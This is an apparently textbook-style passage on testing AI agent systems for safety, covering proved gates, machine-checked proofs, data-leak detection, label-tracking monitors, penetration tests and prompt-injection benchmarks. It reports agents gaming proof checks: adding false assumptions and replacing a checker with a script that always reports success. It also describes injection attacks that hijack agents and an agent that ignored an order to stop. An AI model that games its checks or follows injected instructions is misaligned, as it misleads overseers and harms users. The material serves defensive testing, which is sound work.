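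The main theorem states that, for every policy and every history, any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy as defined in a separate temporal logic. Showing that the agent cannot make a change the policy denies also requires assuming that every consequential call goes through LeanGuard and that the facts LeanGuard reads are true. These assumptions are Premises 1 and 2 of the argument for testing the gate separately.

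Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks from τ²-bench. At least 33 forbidden calls took effect in 1,390 runs without LeanGuard, and none did with it, which its design guarantees. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% without LeanGuard to 70.9% when its denials named the broken rule and 68.9% when they didn't. The drop to 70.9% could be due to chance.

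The experiment also shows that a proved gate can accept false information. A language model simulated the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly, for instance by leaving out the customer's payment limit. LeanGuard then allowed calls based on these records.

The cost was much higher on DTap, a set of prompt-injection tests. In a direct attack, the malicious instructions are in the prompt itself.

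| Domain | Harmless tasks completed, without → with LeanGuard | Direct attacks that succeeded, without → with LeanGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |
| All seven domains | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% |

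The researchers had given the agents permission to read a customer's records and public data but not to change anything, so an agent couldn't book a flight or place a trade. They examined 1,918 harmless cases that an agent solved without LeanGuard and failed with it. The first action LeanGuard blocked was registering a patient in 992 of these cases and some other unauthorized change in 810. So the failures came mostly from the permissions, not from the proved decision procedure.

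The same permissions also account for much of the protection, because an agent that can't change anything can't be tricked into a harmful change. The 0.0% for attacks in travel and finance therefore doesn't predict how safe an agent would be if it could book and trade. Telecom is better evidence, since its harmless tasks rarely require changes.

In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, direct or indirect, the harm was in the agent's reply, and LeanGuard had allowed no call that changed anything. For example, 26.4% of direct attacks that tried to make a medical agent ignore an allergy succeeded, a failure similar to the ward's wrong answer about amoxicillin.

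### Proofs written by language models

Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, says that model checking has traditionally given perhaps 80% of the confidence of a proof for 20% of the effort. He argues that this advantage may be disappearing, because language models became much better at proofs in the summer of 2026, and proofs about systems tend to be long and tedious but don't need deep mathematics. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

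Cheng and colleagues tested how well this works for TLA+. They gave coding agents a specification and a property. The agents had to find the invariants and write the whole proof. The table shows how many of 70 properties each model proved in at least one of three runs at its highest effort setting.

| Model | Properties proved | Cost of all runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 (44.3%) | $329 |
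| GPT-6 Astra | 30 (42.9%) | $1,086 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 (21.4%) | $5,602 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 (10.0%) | $31 |

Sol's proofs cost about $11 each, including its failed attempts. The success rates understate what the AI models can do on simpler systems, because the researchers drop properties that have become too easy. The remaining specifications have between 356 and 1,840 lines, while the ward's model has about a dozen. A current AI model could therefore probably prove that the repaired gate sends each order at most once.

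In most failed attempts, the agent didn't find a strong enough invariant or didn't finish the argument. No model proved that Wildfire, a protocol for keeping processors' memory caches consistent, meets its specification. A failed attempt doesn't show whether the property is false or just hard to prove, but a counterexample from a model checker shows that it is false. The agents regularly used model checkers to test their proposed invariants.

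Proof work can also find errors outside a model checker's limits. While the researchers were preparing the tasks, an agent found an error in MongoDB's specification that needed two routers to occur, but the existing model-checking set-up had only one.

Helwer is therefore right that a proof is now worth trying in many cases where it used to be too much work, but model checking is still the better first step. In the ward example, TLC shows the double-sending bug in a three-step trace that is easy to read. Once the bug is fixed, a language model can attempt the general proof. Helwer also values finite-state checkers because ordinary engineers understand them. He expects the field to split between proofs and deterministic simulation testing, which can check whether running code conforms to its specification.

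Kleppmann's argument also requires that the agent can't change what the checker checks. Cheng and colleagues caught one agent adding a false assumption, from which anything can be proved, and another relying on a statement whose proof it had left out. A third replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The researchers therefore made the specifications read-only, traced every statement that a proof relied on, and repeated the final check in a clean environment. A team that accepts machine-written proofs about its gate should do the same.

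### What a proof leaves to trust

A proof can't show that the specification is right. Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in the specifications they collected, even though model checkers had already tested many of them heavily. In LeanGuard, a language model drafted the τ²-bench policies and people corrected them, and the proofs can't detect mistakes those people missed.

The tools need to be correct too. The theorems about LeanGuard apply to its Lean code, but the computer runs the compiled version. TLAPS, the proof checker for TLA+, relies on several other provers. Cheng and colleagues had to rewrite part of the MongoDB specification because TLAPS expanded a definition incorrectly.

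Adapters are the ordinary code that translates calls and database records into the form that a proved gate expects. LeanGuard blocked 72 calls in the τ²-bench runs because its adapter mishandled the precision of prices. On the ward, a similar fault could let an unapproved order through. If an adapter cut 1.9 mg to 1 mg before passing the order to a proved gate, the gate would find the approval for 1 mg and correctly return ALLOW, and the harness would then send the original order for 1.9 mg. A test can catch this only if it starts with the model's raw call and compares the approval with the order the pharmacy receives.

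## What a data boundary is and how a leak is detected

An order can leave the ward's system only through the pharmacy, so testers can check Commitments A and B against the pharmacy's record. Commitment C (one patient's data never appears in another patient's session or reaches anyone outside the care team) is harder to test because data can leave by many routes and can sit in a store for days before it does.

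Defining a data boundary means stating which data may flow where. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) does this with two sets for each task. The vault contains every field that needs protection, and the allowed set contains the fields that the task requires. A typical *AgentLeak* task has 29 fields in the vault and 3 in the allowed set. The allowed set can also depend on the destination. For example, an agent that books appointments needs the patient's name, but the name may not need to appear in the log.

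| Boundary between | Example of a leak on the ward |
| --- | --- |
| People | Patient 16's allergy appears in patient 17's session |
| Customers | Two hospitals rent the same system, and one receives the other's records |
| Sessions | A diagnosis that a doctor considered and rejected in one session reappears in the next |
| Privilege levels | The harness's password for the pharmacy appears in text that the model reads |
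| Networks | Part of a record goes to a server outside the hospital |

Data can cross a boundary long after the agent obtained it legitimately. *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a legal research agent that helps a lawyer on Monday with a case involving a witness whose identity is sealed. On Friday, the agent mentions the witness to a lawyer from another case team. The agent was entitled to the name on Monday, and someone reviewing only Friday's session would see just a helpful answer.

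### Where data stays

Besides the patient database, an agent system keeps data in the context window (the text the model receives at each step), the agent's memory of past sessions, caches, search indexes, logs, error messages and shared storage such as a common folder.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes how a process that serves many sessions can carry text from one session into the next if it doesn't clear its working memory. Shared memory can leak data even when everything works as designed. In an example from *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), an agent for a research group notes one user's preferred methods in a shared knowledge base. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent's summary reveals the first user's unpublished work.

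Search indexes cause a similar problem when they pool several users' entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments by Mudgal and colleagues in which any one of three measures could block this kind of leak: keeping users' entries in separate stores, filtering by owner during the search, or checking who owns the results.

An error message can leak data by revealing whether a record exists. If a request for patient 16's record returns "access denied" and a request for a nonexistent patient returns "not found", anyone can find out who is in the hospital. *memorywire* (2026), a format for operations on agent memory, therefore returns the same reply whichever condition failed. The ward's gate denies the request before it looks for the record, so its reply is also the same in both cases.

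### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced a strict definition of a boundary without leaks, called noninterference. In the words of the research institute SRI, it means that no action in one domain "can influence subsequent outputs seen by the other domain". On the ward, let s be the secret data, here patient 16's record. Let p be everything else that goes into a run, and let O(s, p) be everything that an observer in patient 17's session sees. Noninterference requires

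O(s₁, p) = O(s₂, p)

for every s₁, s₂ and p. If two runs differ only in patient 16's record, patient 17's session must look the same in both.

Checking a single trace can't establish that a system leaks nothing. Suppose patient 17's session shows the message "ward busy". One system might always show it, while another shows it only if patient 16 has tested positive for an infection, and otherwise shows "ward quiet". Only the second system leaks the test result, but both can produce the same trace. Comparing two runs, one with a positive test and one with a negative test, exposes the difference. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* also contrasts this kind of security with safety properties, since outlawing particular behaviours isn't enough to express it.

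Taken literally, noninterference forbids some flows that a hospital wants. If patient 16's order uses up the last amoxicillin, patient 17's session should report the shortage. *AgentSecBench* (2026) allows for this with a function that specifies what may leak. If a(s) is the permitted part of the secret, the requirement becomes

if a(s₁) = a(s₂), then O(s₁, p) = O(s₂, p)

For the shortage, a(s) is the amount of each drug that patient 16 has used. The tester then compares only pairs of runs in which these amounts are equal.

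*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* handles permitted flows by comparing the agent with a reference program that follows the intended plan. A leak counts against the agent only if the reference program doesn't leak the same information. A proof of such a leak consists of two runs with different secrets and an observation that distinguishes them, so engineers can keep each proof as a test.

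### When the model's output is random

With a live model, two outputs can differ even if the secret had no effect. *AgentSecBench* represents the agent as a function that takes its random choices as a separate input, so a tester can hold them fixed. In practice, the tester does this by using the scripted model.

The tester can also compare the model's inputs instead of its replies. A model's reply depends on its input, its weights and chance. If the harness sends the model the same input in both runs, patient 16's record can't influence the reply, whichever model the hospital uses. This assumes that the model's provider keeps customers' data separate. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* warns that remnants of one customer's prompt can stay in a shared graphics processor's memory.

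Sometimes the secret has to be in the model's input, for example when a doctor may see a psychiatric note but the porter who receives the agent's message may not. The tester then has to compare the distributions of outputs over many runs. These can easily differ for reasons other than the secret. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) found that up to 17% of an agent's results on one security benchmark changed with Python's hash seed, a number that affected the order in which the agent saw its tools. Runs with the same seed were identical. A paired test should therefore fix seeds, tool order and everything else except the secret.

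They also point out that counting disagreements between runs can miss a real effect. Suppose the message mentions medication in 50% of runs with one version of the note and in 60% with another. Two runs with the 50% version disagree with probability

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

and a run with each version disagrees with probability

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5

The disagreement rate is the same, so the tester has to compare the 50% and 60% frequencies directly. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 390 runs with each version.

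### Planted markers

A marker is a unique, made-up string, such as `MK16-7f3a9c`, that the tester puts into patient 16's record. If it turns up in patient 17's session, it must have come from that record, so one trace is enough to prove the leak. Markers don't detect leaks where the record influences the other session without any text being copied, as in the "ward busy" example. Paired runs can reveal these leaks if the tester changes the fact responsible for the influence.

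The form of the marker affects what it tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends invented names, addresses and record numbers in realistic formats. For instance, a log filter that masks phone numbers would ignore `MK16-7f3a9c`, so the tester also needs an invented phone number to check the filter. The search method matters too. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) compares exact matching with matching on normalized text and with attempts to reconstruct the secret from the output.

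Exact matching works badly on text that a model has rewritten. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested detection methods on 1,000 labelled pieces of agent traces. A search for exact markers raised no false alarms but found only 8% of the leaks, and adding patterns for items such as card numbers raised this to 18%. Most of the leaks still missed were paraphrases, such as a sentence about diabetes in place of a diagnostic code. A small language model used as a judge found about 93% of the leaks but flagged around 5% of the harmless pieces. *MemLeak* (2026) used three judging models and compared their verdicts with people's. Unanimous verdicts matched the human verdicts in 96–100% of cases. When only one judge reported a leak, the majority verdict of "no leak" matched the human verdict in only 37.5% of cases, so a person should read those.

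The 8% is less discouraging for a test of enforcement code, because code that fetches the wrong record usually copies it word for word. Paraphrasing starts only when a model rewrites the text, so a tester can find the marker by searching the text before it reaches the model.

Searching only the final answer would miss many leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested pairs of cooperating agents on five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 41.7% of runs, the final answer was clean but a message between the agents or their shared memory contained a field outside the allowed set. These runs made up about 60% of those with a leak. The researchers count any unnecessary sharing between agents as a leak, so the figures don't show how often data reached an unauthorized person.

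When a session ends, the tester should search every store for that session's markers and compare the results with a list of places where they may remain. The hospital may want an audit log to identify the patient, but a temporary file should be gone. A text search can't find markers stored as images or numbers. *MemLeak* tests whether an agent can recover a "forgotten" fact from images it has kept, so the tester should also plant markers in scanned documents. Search indexes often store text as lists of numbers, so the tester has to query the index from another patient's session to see whether it returns a marker.

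Like tests of the gate, these tests need cases that must succeed. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a real fault in a memory service shared by groups of agents. An agent whose trust level was too low could still fetch another group's entry by using the entry's identifier. The service had identified the agent correctly, but the function that fetched the entry checked only that the entry and the request belonged to the same customer. As controls, the testers had the agent read an entry from its own group and had a more trusted agent read across groups. Both reads succeeded. After the repair, none of 36 attempts at the forbidden read succeeded.

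### The fourth planted bug: an old summary in a new session

When a clinician opens a session, the ward's harness puts a short summary of the patient's record into the context window. A language model writes the summary, which takes several seconds, so the harness caches it on disk:

```
opening_summary(session):
    if session.number in cache:
        return cache[session.number]
    text = summarise(record(session.patient))
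    cache[session.number] = text
    return text
```

The harness numbers sessions from a count in memory, which restarts at 1 after a reboot, but the cache survives. Suppose session 1 was about patient 16. After a reboot, a clinician opens a session about patient 17, which also gets the number 1, and the model receives the cached summary of patient 16's record. The gate can't prevent this, because the harness loads the summary without a tool call.

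This scenario finds the bug:

```
start:   empty cache; session count at 0;
         patient 16's record contains MK16-7f3a9c;
         patient 17's record contains MK17-c20e5b
script:  1. open a session for patient 16, then close it
         2. reboot the harness and keep its disk
         3. open a session for patient 17
oracle:  in step 3, the text sent to the model contains
         MK17-c20e5b and does not contain MK16-7f3a9c
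```

In this test, a scripted model returns the whole record as each summary, because a real model might leave out a meaningless string. The oracle requires patient 17's own marker, so a harness that sends no summary fails.

Many test suites reset all state before each test to keep the tests independent. Such a suite can't find this bug, because the reset deletes the old summary. A suite that runs many sessions without a reboot also misses it, because each session gets a new number.

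| | Session count continues | Session count restarts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cache survives | No leak | Leak |
| Cache is empty | No leak | No leak |

Siu and colleagues criticize agent benchmarks for the same reason. Benchmarks that reset the context between tasks remove the data that could leak into a later task.

A paired run also finds the bug. The tester repeats the script with a different allergy in patient 16's record and compares the text the model receives about patient 17 in the two runs. A stateful property-based test can find it too, if its commands include opening sessions and rebooting without clearing the disk.

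The harness can fix the bug by storing each summary under both the patient's number and the version of the record. With the patient's number alone, a clinician could get an old summary that lacks a newly recorded allergy. If clinicians have different access rights, the key must include those too, or a summary written for a psychiatrist could reach someone who is not allowed to read psychiatric notes.

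### Label tracking in Tether

Tests look for leaks in selected runs, while label tracking is meant to prevent them in every run. A label records how confidential a piece of data is or whom it concerns, and the software passes the label on whenever the data moves. *Tether* does this for agents that work in a terminal. In its main example, the user lets an agent upload a status report but wants a company's inventory to stay private. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it and tries to upload the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but the monitor denies the second because copying the inventory changed the file's label from Public to Sensitive.

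Let σ(f) be the label of file f, and let T be the combined label of everything the agent has read. The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into the least restrictive label that covers both. The main rules are:

- When the agent reads f, T becomes T ⊔ σ(f).
- When the agent writes to g, σ(g) becomes σ(g) ⊔ T, because the agent may be writing down what it has read.
- When a command copies f over g, σ(g) becomes σ(f), combined with any label on the folder that contains g.

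The label therefore follows the data through any number of copies.

Levels such as Public and Sensitive wouldn't be enough for the ward, because the records of patients 16 and 17 would have the same label. A better label is the set of patients the data is about, with ⊔ as set union. Patient 17's session may then receive only data whose label contains no other patient. If the cache kept labels, patient 16's summary would have the label {16}, and the harness could reject it even though the session number matched.

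The researchers proved seven invariants of their policy in Lean, for runs of any length. One is that data labelled Secret never enters the agent's context if the agent starts without any. The proofs concern abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". A separate component, Isolate, uses a command's system calls to identify which of these actions the command performed. If Isolate misses a copy, the label stays too low and the monitor may allow a forbidden upload.

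The researchers therefore fuzzed Isolate. A program generates a random plan of file operations and calculates the correct labels directly from it. It also turns each operation into a randomly chosen real command, such as a plain copy or a chain of programs that pass the data along, and runs the commands through Isolate. Any difference between the two sets of labels or decisions points to a bug, as in the comparison of Cedar's production code with its model. Fuzzing and trials against an adversarial agent exposed gaps such as untracked hard links, which are additional names for the same file.

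The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding and system-administration agents:

| Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

On the same runs, Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands, blocked 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. Of *Tether*'s 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files. Many operators would want to stop these edits anyway. Another 17 came from commands, such as text searches, that opened secret files along with all the others.

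The 100% applies only to runs in which every action happened in the foreground and had effects that the system could model. It excludes background processes and database queries, which the monitor can block outright, and harm that depends on meaning, such as a malicious change to code that the agent is allowed to edit. The researchers say that a language model has to read the content in 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena. The real false-alarm rates may be higher than reported, because the researchers refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks. Installing this monitor wouldn't fix the ward's cache, because the harness writes the summaries and the monitor checks only the agent's commands.

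*Tether* tracks one run at a time, so it can't guarantee noninterference precisely and labels more data than necessary. If a program reads one file and then writes another, the second file gets the first file's label, even if the program copied nothing. On the ward, a count of occupied beds would carry every patient's label, and no session could receive it until someone wrote a rule that removes the labels. If that rule also let a diagnosis through, the labels wouldn't show the mistake. A paired run could reveal it by changing one patient's diagnosis while keeping the number of occupied beds the same.

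## Penetration tests of agent systems

A tester who suspects the ward's cache can write a scenario for it. An attacker may find a route that no tester suspected, for example by combining a leftover file with a careless network setting. In a penetration test, people or programs look for such routes with the operator's permission and try to break stated limits of one particular system. A test has six parts:

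- The threat model states who the attacker is, what they can already do and what they want.
- The scope lists the systems and methods the testers may use and those they must leave alone.
- The rules of engagement set the dates, the people to call, and what the testers do if they come across real data or damage something.
- The evidence for each finding lets another person repeat it.
- The repair removes the cause, which may affect more than the case the testers found.
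- In the retest, the testers repeat the attack and close variants of it on the repaired system.

A vulnerability scan is narrower than a penetration test because it compares the system with a list of known flaws, such as outdated libraries. It would miss the ward's repeated session numbers, which exist only in this hospital's code. An automated injection benchmark gives an agent a fixed set of tasks with hostile instructions planted in the material and measures how often the agent follows them. It usually runs on mock tools, so it doesn't test the operator's own gate, caches or network. People who red-team a model's answers try to make it write something harmful, and they can succeed without the model calling any tools.

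### A test plan for Commitment C

To test Commitment C, which forbids leaks between patients' sessions or to anyone outside the care team, the hospital could consider these attackers:

| Attacker | Can write to | Boundary they try to cross |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider who sends letters to the hospital | Documents that staff attach to patient 17's record | From patient 17's record to an outside address |
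| A clinician who treats only patient 16 | Notes on patient 16 and the conversation in patient 16's session | From patient 17's record into patient 16's session |
| A maintenance contractor with a login on the server | Temporary files | From logs, caches and backups to someone outside the care team |
| Someone who already controls the model | Every tool call and every text the model produces | Any of the above |

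The testers can use a scripted model to play the last attacker. They then don't have to find a text that fools the real model, and their results stay valid when the hospital changes models. It is still worth trying to fool the letter writer, because this shows how often the hospital will depend on the gate.

The testers should attack a copy of the ward's system that has the real harness, gate and caches, but invented patients and no connection to the outside. The rules should allow them to reboot the copy, since the fourth planted bug appears only after a reboot and no hospital would want testers to reboot a working ward's system. The hospital also has to decide where the system ends. If a nurse's mailbox forwards everything to a private account, the gate correctly allows a message to her and the data still leaves the hospital.

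The testers plant a marker in each record. An attack succeeds if the marker, or a text that a person can trace to the record, turns up in the wrong session, in an outside mailbox or in a file that the contractor's account can open. What the model writes about its own actions doesn't count. It may claim to have sent a record without calling any tool, or refuse politely after an earlier call has already sent it. The testers should note how far each attempt got:

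| Furthest point | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| The model ignored the planted instruction | The attempt didn't test the gate |
| The model proposed the forbidden call and the gate denied it | The gate worked on this call |
| The gate allowed the call and the network blocked it | The gate has a bug, although the commitment held |
| The data arrived | The system broke Commitment C |

### IBM's tests of two commercial agents

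Most published attacks on agents target open-source software. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues describe two tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on unnamed proprietary products.

The first product was an assistant for programmers who keep their code on GitHub. When a project's owner tagged a bug report, one group of agents located the fault and another could propose a change to the code. The testers considered attacks by a contributor, who could read the code and file bug reports, and by an owner, who could also change the code. Either might try to damage or spy on other people's projects, or to take over the servers that ran the assistant. The testers had the assistant's source code, a diagram of its infrastructure and an isolated copy of the product. They say an outsider could have done the same without the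 source code, but more slowly.

The second product let customers build their own chatbots from ready-made and custom tools. The testers treated the attacker as an ordinary user and asked whether that user could get from the chatbot to parts of the server that no user should reach. They left out the case of a user who publishes a deliberately harmful chatbot, because that wouldn't be a flaw in the platform.

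In both tests they managed to run their own programs on the servers. The weaknesses fall into four classes:

- Reliance on user approval. The assistant's developers took the view that an owner who tagged a report had agreed to everything the agent then did. But a report could contain instructions that the agent read and the owner couldn't see on the page.
- Matching of command patterns. The assistant compared each command with lists of permitted and forbidden patterns, and some permitted commands could start other programs.
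- Weak isolation. The containers in which the agents worked could contact outside servers and reach internal resources, in one case stored copies of other projects.
- Storage that outlived a session. On the chatbot platform, data survived from one container to the next, so one user might find what another user's agent had left behind.

The last class is the same as the ward's fourth bug. The first class is also a risk for Commitment A. An approval on the ward covers one exact order, so hidden text can't widen it, but only if the approval screen shows the clinician the same patient, drug and dose that the gate will compare.

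In the second test, the language model recognised a piece of code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway. A tester who scored only the model's words might have recorded a warning and missed the break-in on the server. The hospital's existing alarms may also miss such a break-in. In IBM's first test, the monitoring system raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

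Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are. Eykholt and colleagues also don't say how many attempts or hours the testing took, so it isn't clear how hard the flaws were to find. They report no retest to show whether the repairs worked.

To see whether agents had become safer, they later reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that ignored Summer Yue's order to stop. The review doesn't show whether the two commercial products had changed. OpenClaw had far more defences than those products, including containers for running commands and lists of permitted users and tools. But its rules applied at several levels, with a complicated order of precedence, and a user could easily write one that didn't do what they meant. By default, the main session ran outside any container and could reach the assistant's own code and settings. In theory, a prompt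 injection could therefore switch off the defences, which breaks Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor. OpenClaw's developers had also reported formally verifying several parts, but they have since withdrawn the repository, so nobody outside can check what the proofs covered.

### Thirteen attacks, five models and two frameworks

IBM's testers looked for any way in. Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, instead ran a fixed list of attacks to compare systems. They built a mock university information service with seven agents and invented students. They built it twice, in AutoGen and in CrewAI, two frameworks for coordinating agents. Then they tried 13 attacks with each of five models, which gives

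13 × 5 × 2 = 130

cases, with one recorded outcome for each.

| Group | Attacks refused |
| --- | --- |
| AutoGen, all models | 34 of 65 (52.3%) |
| CrewAI, all models | 20 of 65 (30.8%) |
| Nova Pro, the highest-ranked model | 12 of 26 (46.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o | 11 of 26 each (42.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 | 10 of 26 each (38.5%) |
| All cases | 54 of 130 (41.5%) |

The ranking of the models means little, since only two attacks separate the first from the last and a second run might have reversed their order. The difference between the frameworks is more consistent. Every attack that worked in AutoGen also worked in CrewAI with the same model, and another 14 worked only in CrewAI, six of them with Grok 2. Nguyen and Husain suggest that AutoGen does better because each specialist agent receives the whole conversation and can recognise an attack in it, but they didn't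 test this explanation separately from the other differences between the two versions.

The 76 successes also include many that an operator might not mind. In 47 of them, the agents revealed details of how the system was built, such as other agents' roles or the list of tools. Another five came from a baseline request for legitimate student data. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the agent attempted it but an outside safeguard stopped it, so a good gate might not have improved the score at all.

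Grok 2's results show why testers have to judge an attack by its effect. In CrewAI, the model answered one attack with the contents of an internal web page that didn't exist, and another with a supposed secret that decoded to "Hello world!". The results table marks both as successes. In a third attack it ran the hostile code, which failed only because the test system wasn't hosted on the cloud service the code tried to reach. From the conversation alone, the two invented answers might have looked like more serious breaches than the third attack.

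### AgentDojo

Researchers at ETH Zurich developed AgentDojo, the set of prompt-injection tests in which Yu and colleagues found their misspelt rule. It has four simulated environments, for office work, banking, travel and Slack messages, each with mock tools. An agent gets an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and encounters a hostile instruction in a tool's output. *The Agent Knew* counts 97 ordinary tasks and 35 hostile goals. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that these combine into 949 pairs: 560 for office work, 144 for banking, 140 for travel and 105 for Slack.

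The benchmark measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often it achieves the attacker's goal. Small programs judge success. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes them as checking the final state of the environment and the trace of tool calls, so an agent that only promises to transfer the money doesn't count as hijacked. *Render Before Reading* (2026) adds a check that is less strict than the usual one and also counts harmful calls with wrong or missing arguments. For the ward, this relaxed count is the better estimate of how often the gate will have to refuse a call.

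The standard attack, an instruction signed in the user's name, now fails against many models but not all. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports that it still succeeded in 28.5% of pairs with the open model gpt-oss. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro had success rates below 10% without any defence. The PIGuard filter reduced these rates to zero but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

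An agent can have an attack success rate of zero without resisting the attacks. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of zero under the default prompt, but the traces showed that it often put off payments whose details were unclear. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act. Siu and colleagues mention the same problem in WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, where some agents seem safe because they can't carry out the hostile task.

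Siu and colleagues have a more basic objection to such benchmarks. One of them reviewed all 45 hostile goals in AgentDojo and WASP and found, for each, a situation in which a user might ask for the same thing. For example, a stranger's e-mail might request a login code as an attack, but a user might also want the agent to forward one. They conclude that a defence must determine who gave the instruction. That is right for a transfer the user might want, but matters less for the ward's commitments, which forbid certain calls whoever asks for them. The gate denies a message about patient 17 to an outside address even if the clinician requested it. It can't stop an attacker's text from causing a permitted message, and a tester should report such messages as a separate kind of finding.

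A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is evidence about a model and any defence attached to it, but not about the ward's harness, because the benchmark never runs that harness.

### Attackers who adapt

Let q(a) be the probability that an attack text a succeeds against a given agent. A benchmark with one fixed text a₀ estimates q(a₀). An attacker who can try texts, observe what happens and revise them is looking for the largest value of q, and

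max<sub>a</sub> q(a) ≥ q(a₀)

so the benchmark gives only a lower bound. The gap can be large, because a developer can train a model against known texts without making it resistant to new ones. One defence with a reported success rate of 2% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks failed 96% of the time once *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adapted the attack to it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found the same when it tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that NIST and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on others. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. They also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which they were not designed for.

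Persistence helps the attacker as well. On five hostile tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each task had a success rate of 57% and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 25 would be

1 − 0.43<sup>25</sup> ≈ 100%

The attack tasks must therefore have differed widely, with some succeeding almost every time and others hardly ever. NIST recommends reporting results for each task separately, since an average gives a harmless e-mail the same weight as the theft of a user's files.

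Developers have begun to test agents against attackers that revise their texts. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports AgentDojo results with an attacking model that gets up to six tries at each case. Six is few compared with the budgets in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), where the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget.

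None of this changes what the gate does with a given call. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for relying on code. An adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts on nine set-ups, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in the application that checked each response before delivery, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A filter can catch a known password more easily than a diagnosis, which a model can paraphrase, so the hospital shouldn't expect the same result for patient records.

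### Guidance from NIST, OWASP and the UK institute

In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise operators to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them, and to bring in independent evaluators. Operators should use AI attackers only where an action outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems. A hospital, for example, should use them only on the isolated copy. After an incident, operators should confirm that logging, network limits and the stop mechanism work before restarting any agents.

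The document only partly applies to the ward. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that it is mainly about agents that depart from their task without being told to. Actions caused by a prompt injection count as instructed, so the outsider's letter about patient 17 falls outside the central definition. A security company's executive writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the monitoring the document describes leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. More specific guidance may follow, since NIST asked in January for advice on how to assess the security of agents (Federal Register, 2026).

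OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, publishes several documents that can help a team write a test plan. Its *AI Testing Guide* reached version 1.0 in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, though OWASP still classes it as an incubator project. The guide has a chapter on threat models, and its tests include checks on limits to agents' behaviour, data leaving a running system, plugin boundaries and the misuse of permitted capabilities. OWASP has also released a stable version 1.0 of AISVS, a standard for verifying the security of AI systems. Its *Gen AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers topics from flaws in models to the way a system is put together, and its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) lists the main risks of agents and ways to reduce them. A hospital can use these documents to check that its plan hasn't missed a kind of attack,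 but it still has to identify its own attackers and boundaries.

The UK AI Security Institute helped with NIST's attacks and was a partner in analysing a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one success against every model. Attacks often transferred from the more robust models to the weaker ones, but seldom in the other direction. A team that wants to reuse its attacks after changing models should therefore develop them on a robust one.

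### What "no findings" supports

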